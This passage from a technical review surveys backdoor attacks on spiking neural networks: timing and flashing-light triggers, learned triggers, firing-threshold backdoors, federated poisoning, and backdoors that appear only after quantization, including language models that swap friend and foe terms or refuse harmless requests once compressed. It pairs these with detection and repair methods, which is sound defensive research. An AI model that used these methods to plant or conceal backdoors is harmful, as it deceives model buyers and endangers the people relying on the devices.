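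On N-MNIST, the squeezed recordings produced a 100% success rate with 59 poisoned files, about 0.1% of the training set. On CIFAR10-DVS, nine poisoned files gave an average success rate of 84%, and 45 files gave 100%, though a separate set of runs with 90 files averaged 78%. DVS128 Gesture was again the hardest to attack. Altering four of its 97 training recordings of the target gesture had no effect, and altering 48 gave 84%.

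To check that the backdoored network had learned the trigger, Riaño and colleagues also applied the three changes to test recordings and gave them to an N-MNIST network without a backdoor. That network chose the target label at most 1.2% of the time, so the squeezed recordings did not simply look like zeros.

Some networks lost much more clean accuracy than those in *T-Backdoor*. On CIFAR10-DVS, a convolutional network fell from 62% to about 54%. On DVS128 Gesture, a spiking transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another) fell from 93% to between 67% and 70%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would have good reason to question the transformer. The N-MNIST networks stayed within two percentage points of their clean versions.

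Shifting the recording rarely worked. Its success rate was 22% on one N-MNIST network and 5% or less in the other five cases, whereas delays in *T-Backdoor* almost always succeeded. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues changed the labels, so their network could reduce its error only by learning the delay. With correct labels, a network can recognise the recording from its content, so learning the shift would barely reduce its error. Their delay also repeats the first frame instead of wrapping around, and they poisoned a much larger share of the training set. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

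Riaño and colleagues attribute the success of squeezing to the leak in spiking neurons, which makes events count for more when they arrive together. A shift leaves most of the gaps between events unchanged. Squeezing probably also makes the digit harder to recognise, which would make the network more likely to rely on the burst.

### What event counts reveal

Event counts would be a convenient check for a buyer, since counting requires neither a trained network nor much computing power. *T-Backdoor* reports that reordering frames changes none of three count statistics, with a value of exactly zero on all three datasets. One of these statistics is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The paper defines it frame by frame:

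D = sum over frames of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a frame's share of the events in the clean recording, and q is the share of the frame in the same position after the change. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to q to avoid dividing by zero.)

In the four-frame example, the clean shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After the swap they are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The second and fourth frames are unchanged and contribute nothing, which leaves:

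D = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.2 × ln 3 ≈ 0.22

So the printed formula gives about 0.22, although the total number of events is the same. The paper's second statistic, the earth mover's distance, measures how much of the distribution has to move and by how many frames. Its printed formula doesn't give zero either, since moving 0.2 of the events by two frames gives 0.4.

A value of zero would make sense if the software ignored the order of the counts, since 10, 20, 30, 40 and 30, 20, 10, 40 are the same four numbers. In a recording of ten frames, no event can move by more than nine positions, so the printed earth mover's formula cannot give a distance above 9. Yet Miah and colleagues report a distance of 247.5 for the static square on CIFAR10-DVS, so they were probably measuring differences between the counts themselves. The reported zeros therefore show that reordering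 escapes a check that ignores order, as any reordering would, but not that it would escape a check that compares each frame with the one in the same position.

A buyer might not be able to make such a check work, because the calculation above compares a recording with its own clean original. A buyer who had the original wouldn't need the supplier's copy, so in practice the buyer has to judge whether a recording looks unusual for its kind. Miah and colleagues tried something similar with an anomaly score based on 100 clean recordings. One of its four parts measures the jumps in event count between neighbouring frames, which depend on order. In the example, those jumps change from 10, 10, 10 to 10, 10, 30. Even so, reordered recordings scored almost the same as clean ones.

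Riaño and colleagues had much more success with a detector that learns from 2,000 clean recordings how events are normally spread over time. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught every squeezed or front-loaded recording and 93% to 94% of the shifted ones. But they didn't test it on recordings with only two frames swapped, a much smaller change than squeezing a whole recording into one frame. They also warn that an attacker who knew about the detector might find a trigger that preserves the features it measures.

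The way software divides a recording into frames also affects what event counts can reveal. Riaño and colleagues used frames of equal duration, so a burst of events shows up as a high count. If software instead starts a new frame after a fixed number of events, all frames have nearly the same count, and swapping two barely changes the counts. *T-Backdoor* reports only tiny changes in the total count for N-MNIST, which suggests that it used such frames. A defender would then have to look at the images, for example for a hand that jumps ahead and back between neighbouring frames. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) is about such blind spots in event representations. A buyer who asks for the raw events with their original timestamps, instead of ready-made frames, can at least choose how to group them.

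### Triggers made with light

After the training data is poisoned, someone must still present the trigger to the finished device. A person in front of a gesture sensor can't swap two frames of their own movement, so an attacker would have to alter the data between the camera and the network, which sit side by side on a chip like Speck. People can move faster or slower, but Miah and colleagues tested only recordings they had altered in software. A light would be a much more practical trigger, because anyone can point one at the sensor.

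Square triggers that work in recorded files are hard to reproduce in front of an event camera. If someone holds up a bright card, the pixels it covers fire briefly and then stop because the brightness is no longer changing. The static trigger of Abad and colleagues has the same events in all 16 frames. With the contrast threshold of 0.2 used as an example earlier, a light would have to grow 22% brighter for each new event. To produce one brightening event per frame for 16 frames, it would have to become almost 25 times as bright, and it would also light up the surroundings.

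Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Flashy Backdoor*, dealt with this in three steps. They first limited the square to some of the frames, a method they call Framed. On DVS128 Gesture, smaller triggers needed more frames. A square filling the whole picture had a success rate of only 19% with one frame, but 99% with two. A square covering 10% of the picture averaged 59% even with eight frames, and results varied widely between runs. Triggers near the end of a recording were also weaker. The researchers suggest that the neurons then have too little time to build up potential, but say this needs more testing.

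The next version, Strobing, puts untouched frames between the triggered ones. The gaps correspond to moments when the light is off and the camera's pixels can adjust again. They made little difference at the start of a recording but helped a lot at the end, where a full-picture trigger in five separate frames reached 100%, compared with 86% for eight consecutive frames. The final version, Flashy, combines the gaps with a trigger that fills the picture, like a flashlight blinking into the lens.

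The networks in the physical test were trained on the gesture dataset with flashes added in software, and the training data included no recordings of real flashes. A data supplier could therefore plant the backdoor without the buyer's camera or any special equipment.

The researchers then recorded four people making the same gestures in front of a newer event camera. They cropped and shrank the recordings to match the original dataset's 128 × 128 pixels, which gave them 89 ordinary recordings and 78 with a flashing light. The light came from either a red laser pointer or a household flashlight 20 centimetres from the sensor at a 45-degree angle. At greater distances, the flashlight's beam spread out too much to produce the trigger properly. The laser worked from different positions and distances, although the paper doesn't give those distances.

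A network without a backdoor got 76% of the ordinary recordings right, compared with over 90% on the original dataset. With the light flashing, its accuracy fell to 62%, and it chose the attacker's target label 9% of the time. Some of the harm in a real attack would come from dazzling the sensor, which requires no backdoor.

The best backdoored networks were trained on a software flash that contained both brightening and darkening events, like most of the real flashes. They chose the target label for 98% of the flashing recordings on average and still got 72% of the ordinary ones right. When the software flash contained only one kind of event, average success was between 38% and 66%, and some networks became much less accurate on ordinary recordings. Results for a single setting could also vary by more than 30 percentage points between training runs. A supplier who can't see or test the buyer's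 network would not know which result to expect.

The flickering lamp imagined at the start is therefore a realistic trigger, at least at close range and under controlled conditions. Riaño and colleagues list changing light, background movement and bad weather among the conditions that still need testing. Timing could be another obstacle. In the physical test, the networks had learned to respond to flashes at the start of a recording. A working sensor records continuously, and the attacker wouldn't know when each new stretch of data begins, so a flash might fall near the end of one, where the digital triggers were less effective.

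The paper also does not test whether ordinary lights could activate the backdoor by accident. If a factory's warning beacon, welding arc or failing lamp resembled the trigger closely enough, the sensor would occasionally misread gestures with no attacker present. Those errors would be dangerous, but they would also give the buyer a chance to find the backdoor.

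## What an outside trainer or a shared training scheme can add

A supplier of recordings has to choose a trigger before training begins and can't ensure that the buyer's network will learn it. Whoever runs the training can fit the trigger to the network as it learns, and can change the neurons as well as the data. When many devices train one model together, each participant gets part of this control. Some neuromorphic chips also keep learning after delivery, so people near the sensor may be able to insert a backdoor then.

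### A different trigger for every recording

Abad and colleagues tested three square triggers and a fourth, which they call dynamic. Only the dynamic trigger requires the attacker to control the training. A second spiking network, the generator, takes a clean recording and produces faint changes across the whole picture. The changes differ between frames and between recordings, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.

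The generator and the classifier (the network that the client ordered) learn at the same time, each with its own loss:

generator loss = sum of loss(f(x + g(x)), target)

classifier loss = sum of [α × loss(f(x), y) + (1 − α) × loss(f(x + g(x)), target)]

Here f is the classifier, g is the generator, x is a clean recording, y is its correct label and target is the label the attacker wants. The generator learns which changes push the classifier towards the target label. The classifier learns to give the correct label on clean recordings and the target label on changed ones. α sets the balance between these two tasks. At α = 0.9, errors on clean recordings count nine times as much as errors on changed ones. γ limits how far the generator can change any value in a frame.

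Every recording appears in both parts of the classifier's loss, so α takes the place of the poisoning rate used in other attacks. The software creates the triggered versions during training and doesn't need to save them, so a client who asked to see the training files would find only clean recordings with correct labels.

Abad and colleagues tried values of α from 0.5 to 0.9 and of γ from 0.01 to 0.1. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST in every setting and on N-Caltech101 in most settings. On DVS128 Gesture, where small squares often failed, it succeeded at least 95% of the time unless α was 0.9. CIFAR10-DVS was harder to attack, and stronger changes raised the success rate but also reduced clean accuracy more.

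The 25 people who looked for squares in sets of four images also looked for this trigger. With γ at 0.1, 96% picked out the altered image. With γ at 0.01, only 4% did, so they evidently couldn't see the trigger. Even so, 4% is surprisingly low, because guessing would have given 25%. If each person made one choice and guessed, the chance of one or fewer correct answers would be under 1%. Perhaps something about one of the clean images drew people to it. The study also included a γ of 0.001, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

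A trigger this faint may be hard to use outside a computer. A change of at most 0.01 turns a 0 (no event) into 0.01 or a 1 (an event) into 0.99, and event cameras can't output fractions of an event. The attacker would have to alter the numbers after software turns the events into frames. If the clean frames contain only whole numbers, rounding the inputs to whole numbers should erase the trigger at every strength in the study.

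An attacker who controls the training can also prepare for later inspection. In one test, Abad and colleagues kept one layer fixed and trained the backdoor into the others, because a common repair method works only on that layer.

### A backdoor tied to the neurons' settings

In *BadSNN*, Miah and colleagues left both the recordings and the labels alone. They picked a small group of training examples that really belonged to the target class. The network trained on every example with its normal firing threshold of 1.0, and on the selected group a second time with the threshold raised to 1.5:

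loss = sum over all examples of loss(f(x), y) + sum over selected examples of loss(f*(x), y)

Here f is the network with normal settings and f* is the same network with altered settings. The altered settings make the neurons fire abnormally, and the network is trained in this state only on examples of one class. It can therefore reduce the second part of the loss by predicting that class whenever its activity is abnormal.

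The attacker then needs an input that causes unusual activity. For photographs, the simple trigger raises every pixel's brightness to a power, much like the gamma setting in a photo editor. A learned trigger makes fainter changes using another network, trained after the backdoor is in place. For N-MNIST, the trigger is random noise of up to 0.03 in each cell of each frame. Empty cells can't go below zero, so the noise can only add to them. Like the faint dynamic trigger, it consists of fractions of events, which a camera could not produce.

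Miah and colleagues report that their triggers increase the number of spikes. This is puzzling, because a higher threshold would normally reduce firing. Deep networks are harder to predict than single neurons, but the paper doesn't explain why training with a raised threshold should make the network respond to extra spikes. It treats both as activity outside the normal range.

The finished model also has to run with a slightly altered threshold. A threshold of 1.0 weakens the attack, and 1.5 lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs too much. The best compromise was usually 1.10. The table gives results for the four datasets, three of which contain ordinary photographs.

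| Dataset | Network | Share of examples selected | Accuracy of honest model | Backdoored model at 1.0 | Backdoored model at 1.10 | Attack success at 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet-19 | 2% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 87.2% | simple 77.8%, learned 82.7% |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 5% | 96.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% | simple 39.8%, learned 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | VGG-16 | 1% | 71.9% | 65.2% | 60.9% | simple 73.9%, learned 57.2% |
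| N-MNIST | small convolutional network | 3% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% | noise 100% |

The attack lowers accuracy more than most poisoned recordings do, by two percentage points on N-MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-100. A higher threshold makes it more reliable but easier to notice. At a threshold of 1.20, both triggers succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10, but the network got only 12% of ordinary images right, little better than guessing.

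Part of the learned trigger's success may not depend on the backdoor. Its network trains against the finished classifier and uses adversarial noise, which can also cause errors in models without a backdoor. Miah and colleagues don't report how often the same procedure would produce the target label on such a model. On CIFAR-10, selecting 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples worked well, but selecting 2% or 4% worked much less well. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation for this than the non-linear relationship they see.

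A bigger problem for the attack is that it failed on two harder datasets in the same group's later tests. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues compared BadSNN with their timing triggers on event recordings. BadSNN succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST, but only 8.44% on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.44% on N-Caltech101. Chance would give about 10% with ten classes and about 1% with 101. BadSNN also lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR10-DVS and from 78.4% to 64.0% on N-Caltech101.

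The N-MNIST figures match the earlier paper's exactly, so they probably come from the same run. The group had an incentive to make its new attack look better, and more careful tuning might have helped BadSNN. Still, the first paper's conclusion that event data are inherently more vulnerable to this method is based on one easy dataset.

### Why a buyer should check settings as well as weights

BadSNN may be of limited use against event-based sensors, but it points to a gap in how buyers inspect models. A network's outputs depend on its firing thresholds as well as its weights, so two deliveries with identical weight files can behave differently, and a fingerprint of the weight file would not reveal the difference.

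A buyer should ask for the number of time steps and each layer's firing threshold, leak and reset rule, both as used in training and as delivered. The trainer should explain any difference. A dishonest trainer could give false training values, so the buyer should also test the model at thresholds slightly above and below the delivered one. All four backdoored networks in the table were more accurate at a threshold of 1.0 than at the 1.10 the attacker would choose. The gap was more than four percentage points on CIFAR-100, but only half a point on CIFAR-10, which would be easy to dismiss.

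Thresholds can also change for legitimate reasons. Conversion software adjusts them to match firing rates, and *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes changing them while a device is in use to help it adapt to new conditions. An altered threshold on a returned gesture sensor would therefore not prove tampering. An investigator would need a record of which changes the maker allowed and when they happened.

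### Many devices training one model

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on many separate devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to some or all of them. Each device trains the model briefly on its own recordings and returns the change in its weights. The server then averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change n) / n

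The maker of a gesture sensor could use shared training to learn from its customers' recordings without collecting them. Any customer could then be the attacker. The server receives only lists of numbers, so nobody there can replay the recordings or check their labels.

Averaging gives some protection, because one attacker among ten has only a tenth of the influence. But the attacker can multiply the malicious change by ten before sending it. Abad, Picek and Urbieta (2024), in *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning*, tested the attack with and without this multiplication, using a square that covered 30% of the picture. They also tested two attackers together, where one added the square to the first eight frames of its recordings and the other added it to the last eight. When someone later uses the trigger, the square appears in all 16 frames. The table shows attack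 success rates when every device took part in every round.

| Dataset | Devices | One attacker, ordinary change | One attacker, enlarged change | Two attackers, divided trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 10 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | 50 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 10 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 50 | 9% | 49% | 61% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 10 | 8% | 18% | 12% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 50 | 7% | 16% | 32% |

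With 50 devices, a single attacker who sent an ordinary change succeeded only 7% to 10% of the time, which is what chance would produce. When the server used only some devices in each round, an attacker who took part early and then dropped out could lose the backdoor, because later changes from honest devices overwrote it.

The gesture results are weak evidence about a real product, because the federated network performed poorly even without attackers. Its accuracy fell from 92% with one device to 72% with ten and 50% with fifty, when each device had only about 24 of the 1,176 training recordings. The backdoor did become effective with more attackers, succeeding 84% of the time when eight of the fifty devices were malicious.

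Splitting the trigger mattered most when devices held different mixtures of digits, as they would in practice. In these tests on N-MNIST, a single attacker with an enlarged change never exceeded 22%, while two attackers with a divided trigger reached 99% or more in most of them. Two attackers also contribute more poisoned data than one, so splitting the trigger may not explain the whole difference.

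In *Spikewhisper*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a similar attack at about the same time and compared it with an undivided trigger. They cut each recording into 18 frames and gave three attackers six frames each. Each attacker added a small square of a different polarity to its own frames and changed the label to the target. The full trigger combines all three pieces.

The simulation had 50 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. The three attackers were in every round, which would rarely happen if a real server chose participants at random. They began attacking after 10 honest rounds on N-MNIST and 25 on CIFAR10-DVS.

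On N-MNIST, a square in a fixed position succeeded more than 99% of the time by round 42. Alone, the three pieces succeeded 0.5%, 2.0% and 1.3% of the time, so someone who found one attacker's recordings and tested the piece in them would see almost no effect. This may be because the network's answer depends on how often each output neuron fires over the whole recording, and a six-frame piece may not raise the target neuron's count enough.

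The attack took longer on CIFAR10-DVS, where the fixed square passed 99% success by round 120 and a moving one reached 95% by round 190. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points.

The undivided trigger did far worse in these tests. It had reached only 2% on N-MNIST when the divided version passed 99%, and about 50% at the same stage on CIFAR10-DVS. But Fu and colleagues gave both attacks the same total number of trigger pixels. An undivided trigger covers three times as many frames, so each attacker using one had to make the squares smaller or poison fewer recordings.

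Either could explain much of the gap, because size had a large effect. After 60 rounds on N-MNIST, a fixed square succeeded 0.3% of the time when it was one pixel wide, 56% at two pixels and 100% at three. The three-pixel square failed in the middle of the picture, where it overlapped the digit.

Duration also mattered. The backdoor failed if each attacker used only two of its six frames, and it took more rounds to form with four frames than with six. When the participants' data were uneven, the attack needed about 60 rounds instead of 40.

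### Screening the changes at the server

Neither group tested a defence that screens the changes before averaging them. The federated study by Abad and colleagues tested only STRIP, which checks inputs on the device when the model is in use. STRIP mixes an input with clean recordings and measures how much the model's answers vary, because a trigger should keep forcing the same answer. Clean and triggered recordings gave overlapping results, so STRIP could not reliably tell them apart.

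Several server defences exist for conventional networks. *SoK* (2025) divides them into methods that detect and remove abnormal changes and methods that combine the changes in a way that a few extreme ones can't dominate. *KeTS* (2025) describes four well-known examples:

- The median method takes the middle value proposed for each weight.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
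- Krum selects the one device whose whole set of changes lies closest to those of its neighbours.
- FLTrust compares each change with one that the server computes from its own small clean dataset, after scaling them all to the same size. An attacker then gains nothing by enlarging a change.

Suppose that, for one weight, seven honest devices propose changes of −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and three attackers each propose 0.50. The plain average is 0.15. The median is 0.015, and so is the trimmed mean if the server discards the three highest and three lowest values. Both rules remove most of the attackers' influence, but not all of it. If the attackers had proposed only 0.03, the same as the highest honest change, both rules would still have given 0.015. Small shifts in the same direction could add up over dozens of rounds.

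Abad and colleagues also mention FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose changes are too similar. Attackers who each train on a different piece of a trigger might produce less similar changes and so escape it, but these two studies don't show whether they would.

The closest test on spiking networks involved attackers who wanted to ruin the shared model. In *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 devices training on CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was about 77% without an attack and fell to between 28% and 34% under the most damaging one. In that attack, malicious devices knew the honest devices' changes to the model and kept their own just close enough to avoid looking unusual.

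When every device sent only the largest 10% of its changes, accuracy rose to between 69% and 73%. A conventional network improved much less, from about 40% to 47%. Sending fewer changes also reduces communication, which suits battery-powered devices, but the network did not learn properly when devices sent only the largest 5%. It is unknown whether this method would stop a backdoor, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs and its most important changes might be among the largest.

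### Chips that keep learning after delivery

Most neuromorphic chips run a fixed network, but some can change their own weights. According to *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026), BrainChip's AKD1000 does this through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, without sending data to another processor. *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks* lists Intel's Loihi and two small research chips, ROLLS and ODIN, as having similar abilities.

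Local learning of this kind needs no labels, so an attacker might need only to control the sensor's input. Suppose someone repeatedly flickers a lamp just before workers make the "go" gesture. Neurons that respond to the lamp would fire shortly before the "go" neuron, and the learning rule would strengthen any connections between them. After enough repetitions, the lamp alone might push the network towards "go". This is a thought experiment, and the available studies don't show that it works on a real chip.

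These studies mostly show general disruption. Sorrentino and colleagues summarise an analysis by Nazari and colleagues, which names harmful training inputs and deliberate hardware faults among the risks of on-chip learning. *Neuromorphic Mimicry Attacks Exploiting Brain-Inspired Computing for Covert Cyber Intrusions* (2025) reports a software simulation of a chip that learns by spike timing. Poisoned inputs reduced its accuracy to 90.8%, and tampering with the weights had a similar effect, whereas a useful backdoor would leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

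Faults in the power supply can also interfere with learning. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) found that these faults could corrupt important training parameters. Sorrentino and colleagues describe experiments in which brief voltage drops or laser pulses changed firing thresholds and sharply reduced digit-recognition accuracy. They add that demonstrations on manufactured neuromorphic chips remain limited.

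In principle, such a fault could raise the threshold of a BadSNN model that had passed inspection at 1.0. The fault would have to be precise, because on CIFAR-10 the model's accuracy was 87% at a threshold of 1.10 but 51% at 1.15.

On-chip learning also makes later inspection harder. Two sensors that leave the factory with identical weights will differ after a month in different rooms, so an investigator can't treat every difference from the original as tampering. A maker that needs on-chip learning can keep a copy of the delivered weights and settings, test the device again after it has learned, and restore the copy if the results look wrong. Buyers can also switch on-chip learning off if they don't need it.

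## Backdoors that appear when a model is converted or compressed

Even a model that never learns after delivery usually changes before it runs on the chip. Trainers tend to deliver weights as 32-bit numbers, which the chip vendor's software rounds to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. If the maker of the gesture sensor tests only the 32-bit file but ships the rounded one, customers get an untested model. An attacker can exploit this by training a network whose trigger has no effect until the weights are rounded.

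### How rounding can make a neuron fire

Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1.8 has ten incoming connections, each with a weight of 0.151. All ten carry a spike at once only when the trigger is present. The potential then rises to 10 × 0.151 = 1.51, which is too low for the neuron to fire. If software rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, each 0.151 becomes 0.2, so the same ten spikes raise the potential to 2.0 and the neuron fires. If the weights had been 0.149, they would have been rounded to 0.1, and the potential would have reached only 1.0.

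In a model without a backdoor, rounding moves weights up about as often as down, so the errors on ten weights would typically add up to about 0.1 in either direction. Here rounding moves all ten weights up, and the errors add up to 0.49.

An attacker can build a network whose backdoor appears only when its weights are rounded to fewer bits. The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, then retrains it to ignore the trigger while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. For example, a weight that rounds to 0.2 might be free to move between 0.15 and 0.25. The retrained 32-bit network no longer has the backdoor, but rounding restores it because the result is the same as rounding the original backdoored network. Coarser rounding gives the attacker more room to change the weights. If the weights span the same range, a 4-bit step is 17 times as large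 as an 8-bit step.

### The first demonstrations

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained conventional image classifiers to behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Without its weighting factors, their loss was:

total loss = loss(f(x), y) + sum over precisions of [loss(f(x with trigger), y) + loss(q(x with trigger), target)]

The symbols are the same as in the earlier formulas, and q is the quantized version of the network f. The trigger was a small white square in the corner. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

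| Network | Attack success, 32-bit | Attack success, 8-bit | Attack success, 4-bit | Clean accuracy, 4-bit | Clean accuracy of honest model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 79.8% | 66.8% |

At full precision, two of the three backdoors had success rates close to the 10% expected by chance. The VGG16 backdoor's rate was further from chance, but the backdoor became reliable only with 4-bit rounding.

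The last two columns show that the backdoored models were more accurate at 4 bits than the clean ones, probably because their training accounted for rounding. A buyer who compared suppliers by accuracy after compression would have chosen the attacker's model.

Compression can also weaken an ordinary backdoor, one not designed with compression in mind. When Hong and colleagues planted one in ResNet18, its success rate was 98% at full precision and stayed above 97% at 8 bits, but fell to 35% at 4 bits.

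Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that the attack works with standard tools for phones and small devices, namely Google's TensorFlow Lite and a test version of Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. They used the two-stage method with three network designs and three image datasets. The trigger had no effect on the 32-bit models, but its success rate was close to 100% after ordinary 8-bit conversion. Google's team confirmed that changes to TensorFlow Lite could not prevent the attack, because it exploits rounding itself rather than a bug in the tool.

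### Whether the attack survives a different compression method

The attacker has to predict how the buyer will round. In the example, rounding to steps of 0.12 instead of 0.1 would turn each 0.151 into 0.12, so the potential would reach only 1.2 and the neuron would not fire.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, August 2026) describes attacks on four language models with roughly a billion parameters each. Compression was the trigger, so the harmful behaviour needed no special input. Two of the models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and the attack made them swap the terms for friend and foe after compression. Before compression, at 16 bits, neither model swapped any of these terms.

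The researchers designed one set of attacks for an 8-bit compression method, then compressed the models with three 4-bit methods, which differ in where they place their 16 allowed values. The translation model NLLB swapped 84% of the terms under the 8-bit method, 46% under a 4-bit method called NF4, and 5% under the other two. The second model, M2M100, swapped 86% under the 8-bit method and about 6% under all three 4-bit methods.

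The M2M100 result may partly reflect the model's poor translation overall. After NF4 compression, M2M100 scored 8.6 on a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, while NLLB scored 35.4. A model that can barely translate will produce few fluent swaps. The other two models had learned to slant political summaries, and the slant mostly or entirely disappeared under the 4-bit methods. All these figures come from single training runs, and the military messages were synthetic.

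This uncertainty protects buyers of neuromorphic chips less than the language-model results suggest. A language model's users can choose among many compression tools, but a chip often works only with its vendor's software. An attacker who knows which chip the buyer has chosen can get the same software and design the backdoor for it.

Forms of compression other than rounding can also activate a backdoor. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) activated one with low-rank approximation, which replaces a table of weights with a simpler one described by fewer numbers. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, reducing the last layer's rank from 10 to 8 raised the attack success rate from 10% to 96%. Pruning, which removes some weights, had a similar effect on a language model.

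They also derived a limit below which compression cannot change an answer. A change is possible only if:

margin ≤ √2 × L × size of the weight change

The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, and L measures how much the scores can change when the weights change. For one image, the margin was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, which is below the margin, so the answer could not change. The answer changed at 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 73, so the limit is very cautious. It would also be hard for a buyer to use, because it requires the margin for an image containing the trigger, which the buyer doesn't have.

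### When the compression tool is malicious

In all these attacks, the supplier tampers with the model before compression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes *QURA*, an attack in which the compression tool adds the backdoor to a clean model. The attacker could run a dishonest online service, work for an honest one, or publish a fake copy of a popular software package.

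The user gives the tool a trained model and a small set of unlabelled examples, which legitimate tools also need to measure the range of values inside the network. The malicious code adds a trigger to copies of these examples. For each weight, it then works out which rounding direction would strengthen the backdoor and which would better preserve accuracy. If the two directions match, it rounds that way. If they conflict, it rounds to strengthen the backdoor for a few weights that matter a lot to the trigger and little to accuracy, and rounds the rest to limit the loss of accuracy.

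Each weight stays within one step of its usual value, so the file looks normal. On a VGG-16 classifier, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.8%. In a preliminary test with a simpler method, Chen and colleagues found it much easier to make the model treat triggered images differently at 4 bits than at 8 bits, where rounding up or down matters less.

A buyer in this position still has the clean original. The buyer can compress it again with a copy of the tool from a trusted source and compare the two compressed files. If the tool gives the same output every time, any difference needs an explanation. Comparing the output with simple rounding to the nearest value is less conclusive, because some legitimate tools also round certain weights away from the nearest value to preserve accuracy. A chip vendor's compiler can do more harm than a rounding tool, especially if the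 vendor has also hidden a circuit in the chip that the compiler can use.

### Reversing the effect of rounding

In June 2026, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a repair for models that turn malicious when compressed. It needs no retraining. The defender quantizes the model once, records how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

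new weight = old weight − α × (rounded weight − old weight)

In the example, rounding moved each weight from 0.151 to 0.2, a change of 0.049. With α = 0.5, the new weight is 0.151 − 0.0245 = 0.1265. This rounds to 0.1, so the ten spikes produce a potential of only 1.0 and the neuron doesn't fire. A weight of 0.19 would move only to 0.185 and still round to 0.2. The repair therefore mainly changes the rounded values of weights that were close to a rounding boundary. An attacker has to put some weights there for the two versions of the model to behave differently.

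Yang and colleagues tried several values of α and required the repaired model to keep at least 98% of its original accuracy. The table shows how the repair affected the attack from *Qu-ANTI-zation* on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 98.2% | 0.4% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
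| ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 97.5% | 1.7% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| VGG13 | 8-bit | 96.6% | 0.4% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| VGG13 | 4-bit | 96.6% | 10.1% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8-bit | 96.7% | 5.2% | 86.4% | 90.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4-bit | 97.9% | 14.3% | 67.9% | 82.2% |

The repair works well at 8 bits but less consistently at 4, the precision that gives attackers the most freedom. On MobileNetV2 at 4 bits, two older defences that change the rounding procedure did better, reducing the attack's success rate to about 1.5% or less. For a second attack on ResNet-18, tested at 4 bits on a harder dataset, no value of α met the 98% requirement, so the model stayed unrepaired. Lowering the requirement to 95% allowed a repair that reduced the attack's success rate to 10%.

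In a language model that inserted a chosen keyword into its answers, the repair cut the keyword's frequency from 93% to 0.07% at 8 bits. It was less effective on a model that had learned to refuse harmless requests, where it cut refusals from 61% to 10% under one 4-bit method. Adding random noise to the weights instead cut refusals to 4%, but noise is unreliable. Although Ma and colleagues recommended it against their own attack, it left the *Qu-ANTI-zation* backdoor in the 4-bit ResNet-18 working 97% of the time.

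These results may also be somewhat optimistic. If triggered examples are available, the procedure picks the α that gives the lowest attack success rate, but a real buyer would have none. Yang and colleagues say that the method doesn't cover malicious compression tools or ordinary backdoors that already work at full precision. The method also assumes that the compression tool always rounds in the same, predictable way.

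A simpler option for a buyer with some clean data is to retrain the model. Hong and colleagues found that briefly retraining the whole network on a small part of the training data reduced their backdoor's success rate to about 11%, roughly chance. Retraining only the last layer was not enough. They doubted that full retraining would be practical for buyers of large models, but it is easier for a network with thousands of parameters, like the digit recogniser on Speck.

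### Converting a conventional network into a spiking one

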